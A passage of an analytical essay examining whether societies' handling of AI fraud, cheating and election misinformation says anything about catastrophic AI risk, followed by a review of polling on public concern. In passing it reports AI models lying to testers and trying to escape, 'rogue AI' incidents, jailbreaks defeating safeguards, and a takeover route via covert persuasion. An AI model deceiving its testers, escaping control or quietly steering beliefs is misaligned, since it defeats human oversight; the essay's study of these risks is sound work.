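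It is less clear that defences kept the harm small. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, reported that cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry was weakening before the midterms. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, recounts that OpenAI caught Iranian operatives who had invented seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories, but only after some legitimate outlets had published their work. Ahmed's colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, found that popular chatbots reliably pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had generated themselves.

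The effect of election misinformation has therefore remained limited, probably in large part because voters already distrusted political advertising and do not easily change sides over a picture. That was fortunate, but it is weak evidence of how well governments and companies would handle a danger that does not depend on persuading anyone.

### Fraud

There are better figures for fraud than for misinformation or cheating, because its victims lose money. In 2025 people reported losses of $20.9 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, 26 percent more than the year before, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Of the complaints, 22,364 involved AI, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2 percent of the complaints and 4 percent of the money, so the average loss in an AI case was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all cases.

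Most of this money, $632 million, went to investment scams, in which criminals use AI to hold thousands of conversations at once or to fake a celebrity's endorsement. Newspapers often describe calls in which a cloned voice sounds like a grandchild in trouble, but the "distress" scams that include these calls cost victims just over $5 million. People over 60 made one in seven of the AI-related complaints but suffered about 40 percent of the losses.

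The true total is probably higher. The FBI notes that investment scams of all kinds cost victims more than $8 billion, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. The gap between that figure and the reported AI losses does not show this by itself, since many scams do not use AI. But victims rarely see how a scammer wrote the messages, so they have little reason to report AI use.

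These figures can't show how fast AI fraud is growing, because the FBI did not record it in 2023 or 2024. Total reported losses from online fraud offer an indirect check. They rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT existed, and then doubled again in the next three years. Online fraud was therefore growing faster in percentage terms before generative AI than after it. AI may have kept up a rise that would otherwise have slowed, but there is no jump in the totals when generative AI arrived.

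The police have had some successes, including an FBI operation that has prevented more than $500 million in losses since 2024 by warning people who are in the middle of a cryptocurrency scam. But victims of the same kind of scam lost $7.2 billion in 2025 alone. Fraud is growing, and ordinary measures have so far failed to reduce it. Society can afford the losses from fraud, which come to less than a tenth of one percent of American output, but that is little help to a pensioner who has lost her savings.

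### Cheating

Good measurements of cheating are rare because students who succeed at it keep quiet. The Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, surveyed 1,041 undergraduates for a February 2025 report and found that 88 percent had used generative AI for assessed work, up from 53 percent a year earlier. Many students only wanted a concept explained or an article summarised, which many universities allow, but 18 percent had put AI-generated text directly into their work.

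Universities catch few of the students who cheat with AI. In June 2025 the Guardian reported, using records it had requested, that British universities had confirmed about five cases of AI cheating per thousand students in 2023–24, up from 1.6 the year before. If only half of the students who pasted in AI text were breaking a rule, universities would have caught about one in eighteen of the rule-breakers, though the figures behind this estimate come from neighbouring years. In an experiment at the University of Reading, Peter Scarfe and colleagues (2024) submitted AI-written answers to online psychology exams on behalf of 33 invented students. The markers, who did not know about the experiment, flagged 6 percent of the answers and on average gave the invented students better grades than the real ones.

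This does not mean that more students cheat than before. Victor Lee, Denise Pope and colleagues at Stanford University had surveyed American high-school students about cheating for years. Before ChatGPT, 60 to 70 percent admitted to some form of cheating in the past month, and the figure had not risen in 2023. That was early, and the tools have become much better since. But schools had got used to a great deal of cheating long before AI.

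Schools have been slow to respond. In a 2025 survey by RAND, an American research institute, only 45 percent of school principals said their school or district had any policy or guidance on AI. Schools and universities know that supervised exams work against cheating, and some have gone back to them. Others find them expensive, or think a three-hour exam is a poor test of what they want to teach. For now they mostly tolerate the cheating. Any real damage would show up years later, in graduates who know less than their certificates suggest, and no current statistics would detect it.

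### Counting incidents

People who want a single measure of AI harm usually use the AI Incident Database's count. The database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. An automated OECD monitor, which searches the world's news more broadly, counted an average of 326 incidents a month in the six months to January 2026.

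Reports of AI incidents have risen, but their number is a poor measure of danger. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) listed 148 new entries for May to July 2026, including 27 on scams and impersonation and 25 on political influence, against 108 in the roundup for the previous winter (Atherton, 2026). Atherton warns against reading such figures as frequencies. For example, an editor decided to search local news in Kosovo and found a cluster of entries about the country's elections. AI use has also grown enormously, so incidents per user may have fallen.

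A count also gives every entry the same weight. The summer list includes both a graduation ceremony in Arizona where an AI name-reader skipped some students and an American strike on an Iranian primary school in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part. A total can't show whether the worst incidents are becoming more severe, which is what matters for catastrophic risk.

Companies' ratings of their own performance are perhaps more informative. In a survey that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey, 8 percent of organisations reported an AI incident in both 2024 and 2025. The share that rated their response to incidents as excellent fell from 28 to 18 percent, and the share that thought it needed improvement rose from 13 to 21 percent. Organisations may have become worse at responding, or more honest about how well they respond. Neither explanation fits the idea that institutions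 are steadily getting better at handling AI.

### What quiet years can prove

So the record is mixed. Even if it were perfect, people would need a reason to think that success in controlling deepfakes predicts success in preventing catastrophes from engineered pathogens or uncontrolled AI.

Bertrand Russell described the problem in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). A man feeds a chicken every day, and the chicken comes to expect food when it sees him, until one day he wrings its neck. Russell remarked that "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature would have been useful" to the chicken. The chicken had counted its meals correctly, but it couldn't work out from them whether its owner was kind or was fattening it, because either would have fed it every day. It would have learned more from finding out why he kept chickens, or from noticing what happened to the older ones.

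The story shows that the value of a safe record as evidence depends on how much more likely that record would be under one explanation than under another. Past safety is still some evidence, since most things that have gone well for a long time continue to do so.

As the earlier calculation showed, four years without a catastrophe barely help anyone choose between yearly risks of 1 percent and 0.1 percent. They should count for more against a higher risk, such as 5 percent a year, which would make a catastrophe more likely than not within fourteen years. The chance of four years without a catastrophe is 81.5 percent if the yearly risk is 5 percent, and 99.6 percent if it is 0.1 percent. Someone who began by thinking these two risks equally likely should lower the probability of the 5 percent risk from 50 to 45 percent. It would take 44 years in total without a catastrophe to bring that probability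 down to 10 percent.

Even this overstates the evidence from the quiet years if the AI systems of the time were too weak to cause a catastrophe. If no system since 2022 could have caused one, a quiet period was certain under both hypotheses, and the probability stays at 50 percent. If only the systems of the past year could have, it falls to 49 percent.

Statisticians have a method that avoids starting from invented probabilities, which some readers dislike. It rules out, with the usual 95 percent confidence, any yearly risk that would have given four years without a catastrophe less than a 5 percent chance of happening. Only risks above about 53 percent a year meet that standard, and hardly anyone believed the risk was that high. Ruling out a 5 percent yearly risk in the same way would take 59 years without a catastrophe.

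Both methods treat the years only as repetitions. People who are calm about AI can object that they have also seen how institutions dealt with voice fraud, fake robocalls and other harms, which is the kind of evidence the chicken lacked.

### What handling small harms would add

The same calculation can include the objection. Suppose societies have a general competence at dealing with AI that affects small and large harms alike. If the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.1 percent, this competence is high, and societies handle each small harm successfully 95 percent of the time. If the risk is 5 percent, they succeed 90 percent of the time. Now suppose they have faced 20 small harms and handled every one.

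A run of 20 successes has a probability of 36 percent in the competent world and 12 percent in the other. Seeing such a run lowers the probability of the dangerous hypothesis from 50 percent to about 25 percent, a much bigger drop than four quiet years could produce. On these assumptions, people who became calmer after watching societies cope would have been reasoning well.

But failures then count too, and each counts for more than a success. A failure is twice as likely in the less competent world (10 percent against 5), so each one doubles the odds that we live in that world, while each success lowers those odds by only about 5 percent.

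| What people observe | Probability that the yearly risk is 5% |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| Four quiet years, with AI that could have caused a catastrophe | 45% |
| Four quiet years, with AI that could not have | 50% |
| 20 small harms, all handled | 25% |
| 20 small harms, one failure | 42% |
| 20 small harms, two failures | 60% |
| 20 small harms, three failures | 76% |

The conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether each small harm counts as a success or a failure. Someone who counts growing fraud and tolerated cheating as failures could start from the same assumptions as an optimist and end up more worried than before. An optimist might reply that fraud was already growing and schools already tolerated cheating before AI, so neither is a failure to handle AI. That is a fair point about causes, but the same reasoning applies to apparent successes. If elections stayed calm because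 voters are stubborn, that is not a success at handling AI either.

Twenty is also a generous count. Banks, courts and police dealt with many of these harms using the same staff and methods, so the 20 successes may amount to only five separate tests of competence. Five successes would lower the probability of the dangerous hypothesis to 43 percent, only a slightly larger drop than the quiet years produced. The rates of 95 and 90 percent are also guesses. If the rates in the two worlds were closer, such as 99 and 98 percent, even 20 independent successes would lower the probability only to 45 percent.

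The most important assumption is that handling both kinds of harm takes the same competence. If it doesn't, 20 successes with small harms are no evidence about catastrophe, and the probability should not change. Someone who gives even odds to a shared competence should end up halfway between the original probability and the updated one, at about 38 percent.

### Do small and large harms share causes and defences?

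Success against fraud may not carry over to catastrophic risks, because the same success rate can be excellent against one danger and inadequate against another. A bank that stops 95 percent of frauds is doing well, and it can refund the victims of the rest. If a health service stopped 95 percent of attempts to release an engineered pathogen, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeded. The first failure could kill millions of people, and nothing could reverse that loss.

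Banks also get better at stopping fraud because fraud is common. An analyst who misses a new trick will see it again within days and can quickly add a rule to catch it. Defenders can't learn this way from rare catastrophes, as Wiener argued, so those working against engineered pathogens can practise only in exercises and laboratories.

Some defences guard against both small and catastrophic harms, and their record deserves more attention than that of banks or exam boards. AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, whether for a fake image of a burning ballot box or for advice on a virus. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models earned good or very good ratings on a standard safety test in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Companies add extra protection for biological weapons,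 so the tests may understate their defences there. Still, preventing catastrophic misuse also requires resisting jailbreaks, and the companies have not mastered this even on a small scale.

Monitoring accounts for misuse is a more encouraging case. OpenAI found the Iranian operatives by noticing how they used ChatGPT, and a company could in principle notice a would-be poisoner in the same way. But the Iranians had to produce a stream of stories, which gave investigators many chances to spot them. Someone planning an attack might ask a few careful questions and leave, or run an openly available model on a private computer, where no company can monitor its use.

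In some accounts of how AI could take over, a system gains influence by quietly steering what people believe. If eight weeks of hidden argument shift opinion by one point, as in the experiment on covert persuasion, that route looks slower than many people had supposed. But the experiment tested today's chatbots in short political arguments, and its result is no reason to worry less about an AI that openly makes its case, which moved people much further.

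In almost every case of fraud, cheating and fake news, a person wanted to do something wrong and the AI did as it was told. The record therefore contains a good deal of evidence about how societies deal with such people, but its biggest gap is that it has almost none about AI that acts against its makers' wishes. People who mainly fear misuse can take some comfort from the past four years, if they look at the right defences. Incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face are more relevant for people who mainly fear loss of control.

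Someone who believes in general competence could still argue that well-run countries tend to handle disasters well, even unfamiliar ones. Covid-19 tested this idea. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which ranked 195 countries by their readiness for epidemics, put the United States first and Britain second. Both countries then suffered heavy losses, and many people stopped taking the index seriously. But when Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) adjusted for the age of each population and for deaths that governments had failed to record, countries with higher scores did tend to lose fewer people. The United States remained a clear exception, with far more deaths than its top score would suggest. On average, ordinary competence seems to carry over to large disasters, which gives some support to the calm view.

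## Public concern about catastrophic risk, 2021 to 2026

If coping with small AI harms has made people complacent about catastrophe, the plainest sign in opinion polls would be a fall in concern.

Most polls on AI can't show a trend in opinion, because the pollster asked the question only once. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable opinion data over many years is rare. Only a few questions about AI have been put to similar people at least twice, and most of those were asked in the United States.

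### Repeated questions

The polling firm YouGov asks Americans how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". On 3 April 2023, four months after the launch of ChatGPT, 46 percent of the 20,810 adults polled were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). The share was 43 percent that November (YouGov, 2023) and 36 percent at the end of 2024, according to Nanji in *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* It rose from 37 percent in March 2025 to 43 percent in June (YouGov, 2025). In a poll from 31 March to 2 April 2026, 45 percent were concerned, with 18 percent of respondents "very" concerned and 27 percent "somewhat" concerned (YouGov, 2026).

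Concern therefore fell by ten points to 36 percent in about twenty months, then rose to 45 percent. Each poll since late 2024 covered about 1,100 people, which gives a margin of error of about four points, or between five and six for the difference between two such polls. The fall and the rise are both too large to be chance, but the one-point difference between April 2023 and April 2026 could be. More people answered "not sure" in 2026. Among those who gave a definite answer, about 54 percent were concerned in each year.

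Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asks more broadly whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. According to its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), 37 percent were more concerned than excited in November 2021 and 38 percent in December 2022. The share had reached 52 percent by the summer of 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. The 2021 question began with a short description of what AI programs do, but Pew had dropped this by December 2022, so the change in wording does not explain the jump.

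Pew's question about AI in daily life covers scam calls and lost jobs as well as catastrophe, so its results provide little evidence about concern over extinction. They do suggest that Americans have not relaxed about AI in general. Concern rose within months of ChatGPT's launch and has stayed higher for three years, while the share who are mainly excited fell from 15 percent in December 2022 to 9 percent in June 2026.

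The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of extinction risks, asks Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a hundred years. The question does not mention AI. The share of respondents who name AI, robots or computers has risen in every survey, from 7 percent in December 2022 to 34 percent in 2026.

| Share of Americans (percent) | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
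|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | – | – | 46, then 43 | 36 | 37, then 43 | 45 |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Name AI, unprompted, among three likeliest causes of extinction | – | 7 | 12 | 15 | 24 | 34 |

Each of the Observatory's samples has only 300 people, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The change from 12 to 15 percent could easily be chance, but the rise from 7 to 34 percent could not. The Observatory warns that some participants do not take the question seriously and that the 34 percent means little on its own. The question also measures what comes to mind, not how much it worries people, since a person may list AI third and think it very unlikely. Still, the unavailability heuristic that Wiener described, in which a danger seems unreal because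 no examples come to mind, appears to have weakened for AI.

Between 2016 and 2023, YouGov (2023) asked people in Britain to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. The share choosing robots or AI was 5 percent in 2016, 7 percent in February 2022 and 17 percent in spring 2023. No other cause gained support between February 2022 and spring 2023, though nuclear war was still the most common choice at 55 percent.

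None of these series shows lower concern in 2026 than in early 2023. The dip in between still needs an explanation, because it could be the habituation that the complacency view predicts.

### How much depends on the wording

Changes in public concern are best judged from questions repeated over time, because selected polls can support almost any claim. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), released on 30 September, found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. YouGov's figure from April was 45 percent, but the difference between two separate polls does not establish a rise.

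Quinnipiac's question was easier to agree with than YouGov's. Quinnipiac asked whether future systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and a person can say yes while thinking that the threat would come to nothing. YouGov asked about AI that ends the human race. Quinnipiac also recorded an answer from 98 percent of people, while 18 percent of YouGov's respondents chose "not sure", and many undecided people will say "somewhat concerned" if they aren't offered another option. Quinnipiac's poll also followed that month's warnings about rogue AI agents. Some of the difference may be a real rise in concern, but nobody can say how much without an earlier poll that used the same words.

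Other individual polls vary just as widely. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported in mid-September that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk. In Britain, YouGov found in December 2025 that 75 percent were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. The 2023 figure was 17 percent, but that question made people choose between AI, nuclear war, climate change and other dangers.

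Even careful poll questions can produce inconsistent answers. In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about the end of the human race from any cause, and 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned. When it then asked about particular causes, 66 percent were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race, and one in four were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion doing so. Anyone concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons is concerned about extinction, so the first figure should have been at least 66 percent. Naming a cause helps people picture it, and concern rises.

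"Concerned" is also ambiguous. One person is concerned because she thinks extinction is likely, another because she thinks even a tiny chance of it is terrible, and a poll counts them together. The level of concern in any one poll is therefore weak evidence of whether people are complacent, and changes in the answers to a repeated question are better evidence.

### Why concern dipped in 2024

Changes in YouGov's samples are probably a poor explanation for the dip. The polls of April and November 2023 covered all adults, while those since 2025 covered adult citizens. But within days of the first poll, YouGov ran another among 1,000 adult citizens, and the result was again 46 percent. This was despite YouGov moving the question away from one about a pause in AI research, asking first about extinction in general, and letting people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity. The low point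 also appears in two separate samples, the one in late 2024 and the 1,132 citizens whom YouGov (2025) questioned in March 2025, so it was not due to chance in a single poll.

Fading news coverage is a more plausible explanation. Shortly before the first poll, more than a thousand technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and YouGov quoted the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity" in its preceding question. YouGov attributed the sudden British rise in concern in 2023 to headlines about similar warnings. The American polls therefore probably began when concern was near a peak, and concern usually falls from a peak whether or not people have grown used to deepfakes.

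Polling of American workers gives this explanation some support. The share who told YouGov they were concerned about losing their job, hours or pay to AI was 35 percent in July 2023, 34 percent in August 2024, 35 percent in June 2025 and 36 percent in April 2026. Workers can judge that danger partly from their own workplace, but they know about extinction only from what others tell them. Concern about extinction moved by ten points and back, while concern about jobs hardly changed.

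Habituation remains a possible explanation. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. Because the question is about AI's overall effect, a decline in headlines about extinction explains this dip less well than it explains the dip in YouGov's polling. Millions of people tried chatbots in those years and most suffered no serious harm, which could have temporarily improved their view of AI.

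The best hint of habituation is in the answers by age. In April 2023, 60 percent of Americans under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, against 30 percent of those aged 65 and over. Three years later the figures were 43 and 44 percent, though the overall share had hardly changed. The fall among the young and the rise among the old both look too large to be chance, even in such small subgroups. Young people use AI more than older people do, so they have had more opportunity to get used to it.

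Young Americans are less afraid of extinction from AI, but many still expect the technology to do harm. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, 47 percent of people under 30 expected AI to affect the country badly over the next ten years, a higher share than in any other age group. They may have come to fear nearer harms instead, which would fit the complacency view, or they may simply have heard more arguments against fearing extinction.

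The complacency view also starts from the claim that people grow used to small harms, but they do not seem to have done so. The share of Americans who were very concerned about misleading deepfakes rose from 58 percent in March 2025 to 63 percent in June, and was still 63 percent in April 2026. More people were very concerned about deepfakes than about any other harm on YouGov's list. But polls may miss part of the effect, since Dillon and Tinsley's participants felt safer without changing the odds they stated.

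### Why it rose again

The Existential Risk Observatory's author thinks that faster AI progress and what he calls "the rogue AI summer", with its media attention, may have caused the latest rise. The break-in at Hugging Face could well explain part of the increase from 24 percent in December 2025 to 34 percent. But it cannot explain the earlier rise in YouGov's figure, which had gone from 37 to 45 percent by April 2026, three months before OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

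Americans' opinion of AI worsened on several measures. Between December 2024 and June 2025, the share who thought AI's effects on society would be negative rose from 34 to 47 percent, and concern about extinction rose by seven points over roughly the same months. Pew found that the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the next twenty years rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026. These increases fit the argument that worry about one AI danger spreads to others, but they fit equally well with some other cause, such as dislike of AI companies, having raised all the figures.

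Concern has also grown outside the United States. In Australia, the share of people who think AI's risks outweigh its benefits rose from 52 percent in 2024 to 64 percent in 2026, according to the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026). In Britain, the polling firm Ipsos (2026) found anxiety about technology at record levels in its long-running survey, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry after the September warnings. American politics and data centres are unlikely to explain all of this.

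These figures could still support the complacency view. The share of Americans concerned about extinction was the same in April 2026 as in April 2023, although AI had become far more capable and models had lied to their testers and tried to escape. If the danger grew and concern did not, people became complacent relative to the danger, even though no poll showed a fall. But if the 46 percent of 2023 was mostly a reaction to a week of headlines rather than a measured response to the danger at the time, the same figure three years later is not evidence that people had stopped responding.

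### Liberals and conservatives

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported in September 2026 that 61 percent of liberals were concerned about this risk, up from 42 percent in 2023. Among conservatives, the figure was 44 percent, compared with 45 percent in 2023. Unless moderates have become much less concerned, the national figure has risen since 2023, but conservatives have not contributed to the rise.

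The political gap seems to have opened late. Using data from October 2025, Clearer Thinking, a group that produces tools for better reasoning, found that political alignment had no significant effect on how concerned Americans were about AI overall. In April 2026, YouGov found 52 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans concerned about extinction. These figures by party are not exactly comparable with the September figures by ideology. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a late September poll for the Economist, also found a wide gap, with 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

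Getting used to small harms does not explain this split between liberals and conservatives well. Both groups get the same scam calls and see many of the same fake videos. If living with these harms were the main influence on concern about catastrophe, concern in the two groups should have moved more or less together instead of separating within a few months.

Who gives the warning probably matters more. Engagious, a research firm that tests political messages, told Americans to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. According to the firm's *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Conservatives had also heard Vice President Vance say that Americans should not be scared. Neither group trusts the messengers much, since 74 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or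 no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

The partisan split is smaller on policy. Annenberg found in the summer of 2026 that 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and the Republican share was up five points since the spring. Engagious tested six policies, including a "kill switch" for crises and tighter export controls on chips, and people supported them whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So conservatives who do not fear extinction may still vote for a politician who wants safety rules, if they care enough about AI for it to affect their vote.

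### Belief and salience

Few American voters rank AI among their top issues, even when they think it is likely to cause human extinction. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from around the beginning of June. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named it as one of their two most important issues. Twenty-five percent of all respondents thought extinction was likely and did not name AI.

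That leaves about 2 percent of voters who both expect extinction and put AI in their top two issues. About 7 percent of those who think extinction is likely put AI in their top two, compared with about 5 or 6 percent of everyone else. The figures are rounded, so the comparison is rough, but people who believe AI will probably kill everyone seem hardly more likely to treat it as a leading political issue. Most voters who do treat it as one do not expect extinction, and are presumably concerned about jobs, children or electricity bills.

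This has several possible explanations. Some people probably give pollsters dramatic answers that they don't really believe. In 2023, 18 percent of Americans told YouGov that humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, but they can't all have been living as if that were true. Others may believe that humanity is at risk but see no connection with voting, because no candidate promises to prevent extinction or because they think nothing can. A question that allows only two issues can also miss real concerns. Two-thirds of Americans were concerned in 2023 about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and few of them can have voted on that issue.

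Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's polling, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger remains theoretical for voters until they see an effect in their own lives. They point out that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two that AI has already affected most. Jain compares AI to abortion. Polls before 2022 showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once the Supreme Court did it. Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would make AI matter to voters in the same way.

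Low salience is more promising evidence for the complacency view than the trends in concern. It would explain why politicians are not afraid to ignore the three-quarters of Americans who wanted more regulation of AI in YouGov's April 2026 poll. But a single poll cannot show whether salience has fallen since 2022, and salience was surely close to zero before ChatGPT. If Wiener is right that people neglect rare catastrophes anyway, small AI harms may not be the cause of the low salience.

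### Do people who use AI worry less?

Heavy users of AI have had the most chance to get used to it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in June and July, 29 percent of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over ten years. The share was 40 percent among people who had used it only a few times in the past month and 54 percent among those who had not used it at all.

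A poll that finds AI users calmer than non-users does not show that using AI calms people, because those who dislike AI may avoid it. Some people do hold back: in King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), 42 percent deliberately limited their use of AI, largely because of privacy and security.

The Annenberg survey also shows signs of this sorting. Between the spring and summer of 2026, the share of Americans who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16 to 21 percent, and the share who used it almost every day fell from 22 to 16 percent. Over the same months, the share with negative views of AI rose from 46 to 54 percent among non-users and fell from 34 to 29 percent among heavy users, but hardly changed in the country as a whole. If people who disliked AI gave it up in May, users would look less negative and non-users more negative without anyone changing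 their opinion. The groups are small enough that chance may also have played a part.

The differences by age also do not fit the idea that using AI makes people much less worried. Only 15 percent of people under 30 had not used AI in the past month, compared with 34 percent of those aged 65 and over, yet the younger group was far more likely to expect a negative impact.

Concern about extinction, by contrast, has been higher among people who use AI more or know more about it. In April 2023, 63 percent of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. In late 2024, Nanji reported a similar difference by knowledge, with 49 percent concerned among people who said they knew a great deal about AI and 36 percent overall. The early users may have been people who read about AI and so came across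 the warnings. They may also have found the tools more impressive than other people imagined.

People can also like a tool while fearing its effect on the world. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 46 percent of Americans expected AI to have a bad effect on society, but only 28 percent expected a bad effect on their own lives. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found in October 2026 that half of Britons used AI every week despite their concerns. Regular use could well improve people's opinion of what AI does for them without changing their opinion of catastrophic risk.

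Interviewing the same people twice is a better way to look for an effect of AI use. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. The share expecting a negative impact showed no clear change. It fell by 1.4 points, with a plausible range from a fall of 5.1 points to a rise of 2.3. Opposition to new local data centres rose by 12.5 points among the same people, so the method could detect change.

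The panel shows that Americans did not, on average, grow calmer about AI's effect on the country during those four months. It cannot yet show how using AI affects a person's opinion, because Annenberg has not published a comparison of people who started using AI, people who stopped, and people whose use did not change. If new users became calmer than similar people who still did not use AI, that would be evidence of a calming effect. Even then, people who start using AI may already have begun to like it. The question also asked about AI's impact in general, so respondents could answer it without considering extinction.

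## How people respond to large risks after meeting small ones

Experiments that randomly assign what people see can avoid the differences between groups that make polls hard to interpret. A few have done this with AI, though none has tested habituation directly. A serious incident in July 2026 also tested how the American public and Congress would respond.

### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists from the University of Zurich, ran the largest experiments, published as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in the first half of 2024 to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm that AI already does.

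They put each person at random into one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, another read about the benefits of AI, and the last read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would differ only in what they read about. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on one or more of these measures:

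- Capability: how likely AI is to cause the problem or be capable of causing it.
- Likelihood: how likely the problem is within the next ten years.
- Impact: how significant it would be if it happened.

The first study asked about capability. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that people might be mixing up likelihood and impact in their answers, so the second study asked about those two separately, and the third asked about all three. The table gives the effect of reading about extinction, compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the 69 hypotheses they had registered in advance. With that many tests, three or four would usually look significant by chance alone.

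| Change in rating after headlines about extinction | Study 1 (3,000 people, US) | Study 2 (3,000 people, US and UK) | Study 3 (4,800 people, US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks, 1–5 scale | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| Capability to cause existential risks, 1–10 scale | – | – | +0.31 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks, 1–5 scale | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks, 1–10 scale | – | – | +0.14 |
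| Likelihood of immediate risks, 1–10 scale | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks, 1–10 scale | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

People who read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their concern about present harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. The only hint that reading about extinction distracted people from present harms came in the second study, where concern about those harms fell by 0.42. That fall narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger third study did not replicate it.

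Participants thought AI was much more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and much more likely to cause them, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. This is odd if existential harm means that everyone dies. Both ratings may have been near the top of the scale, leaving no room for a difference. Or sympathy may have failed to grow with the number of victims, as Wiener described.

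*Existential risk narratives* therefore gives good evidence that individuals do not replace one worry with the other after reading a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people see human qualities in AI, notes that this leaves open the effect on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Research on Covid and the climate found a similar split, with worry holding up while public discussion moved to other topics.

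### The missing reverse test

Testing the complacency view requires the opposite experiment, measuring whether people who have encountered present harms respond less to the prospect of catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi came close to running it. One of their groups read only about present harms and, like the other groups, rated existential risks. The article plots each group's ratings, but its text doesn't estimate whether this group worried less about catastrophe than people who had read nothing. Nobody seems to have published a separate experiment on the question.

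The data are in a public Harvard archive, so another researcher could make the comparison in an afternoon. Judging by the published figures, the third study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a change of about 0.15 points on the five-point scale, which is a little over half the effect of the extinction headlines.

Even a clear result would be weak evidence about habituation, because reading five mildly alarming headlines about AI harms is very different from living through years of harms that came to little. A better experiment would last for weeks. One group would regularly receive short reports of AI frauds and fakes that institutions had dealt with, another would receive the same reports with the harm left unresolved, and a third would receive unrelated news. Everyone would then read the same account of a serious AI incident.

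If the people who had read about successful coping reacted less than the people who had read unrelated news, that would be habituation. A stronger reaction would mean that familiar harms had sharpened their response. Comparing them with the people who had read about unresolved harms would show whether the coping mattered or only the repetition. The experiment on covert persuasion lasted eight weeks, so an experiment of this length is feasible.

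A study of this question would need to record what people do as well as what they believe. In Dillon and Tinsley's research, participants driving a simulated Mars rover took more risks without changing their estimates of the odds. Hoes and Gilardi took a step in this direction by including a petition for responsible AI development among their measures.

### Messages that make people want to act

Trippenbach and colleagues focused more on action than on worry. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. The 18 messages covered six themes, with three messages on each: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

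Each person saw four messages picked at random, chose the most and the least compelling, and repeated this 15 times, so each message came up about three times per person. This method, which pollsters call maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, whereas people who rate messages one at a time often call nearly all of them important.

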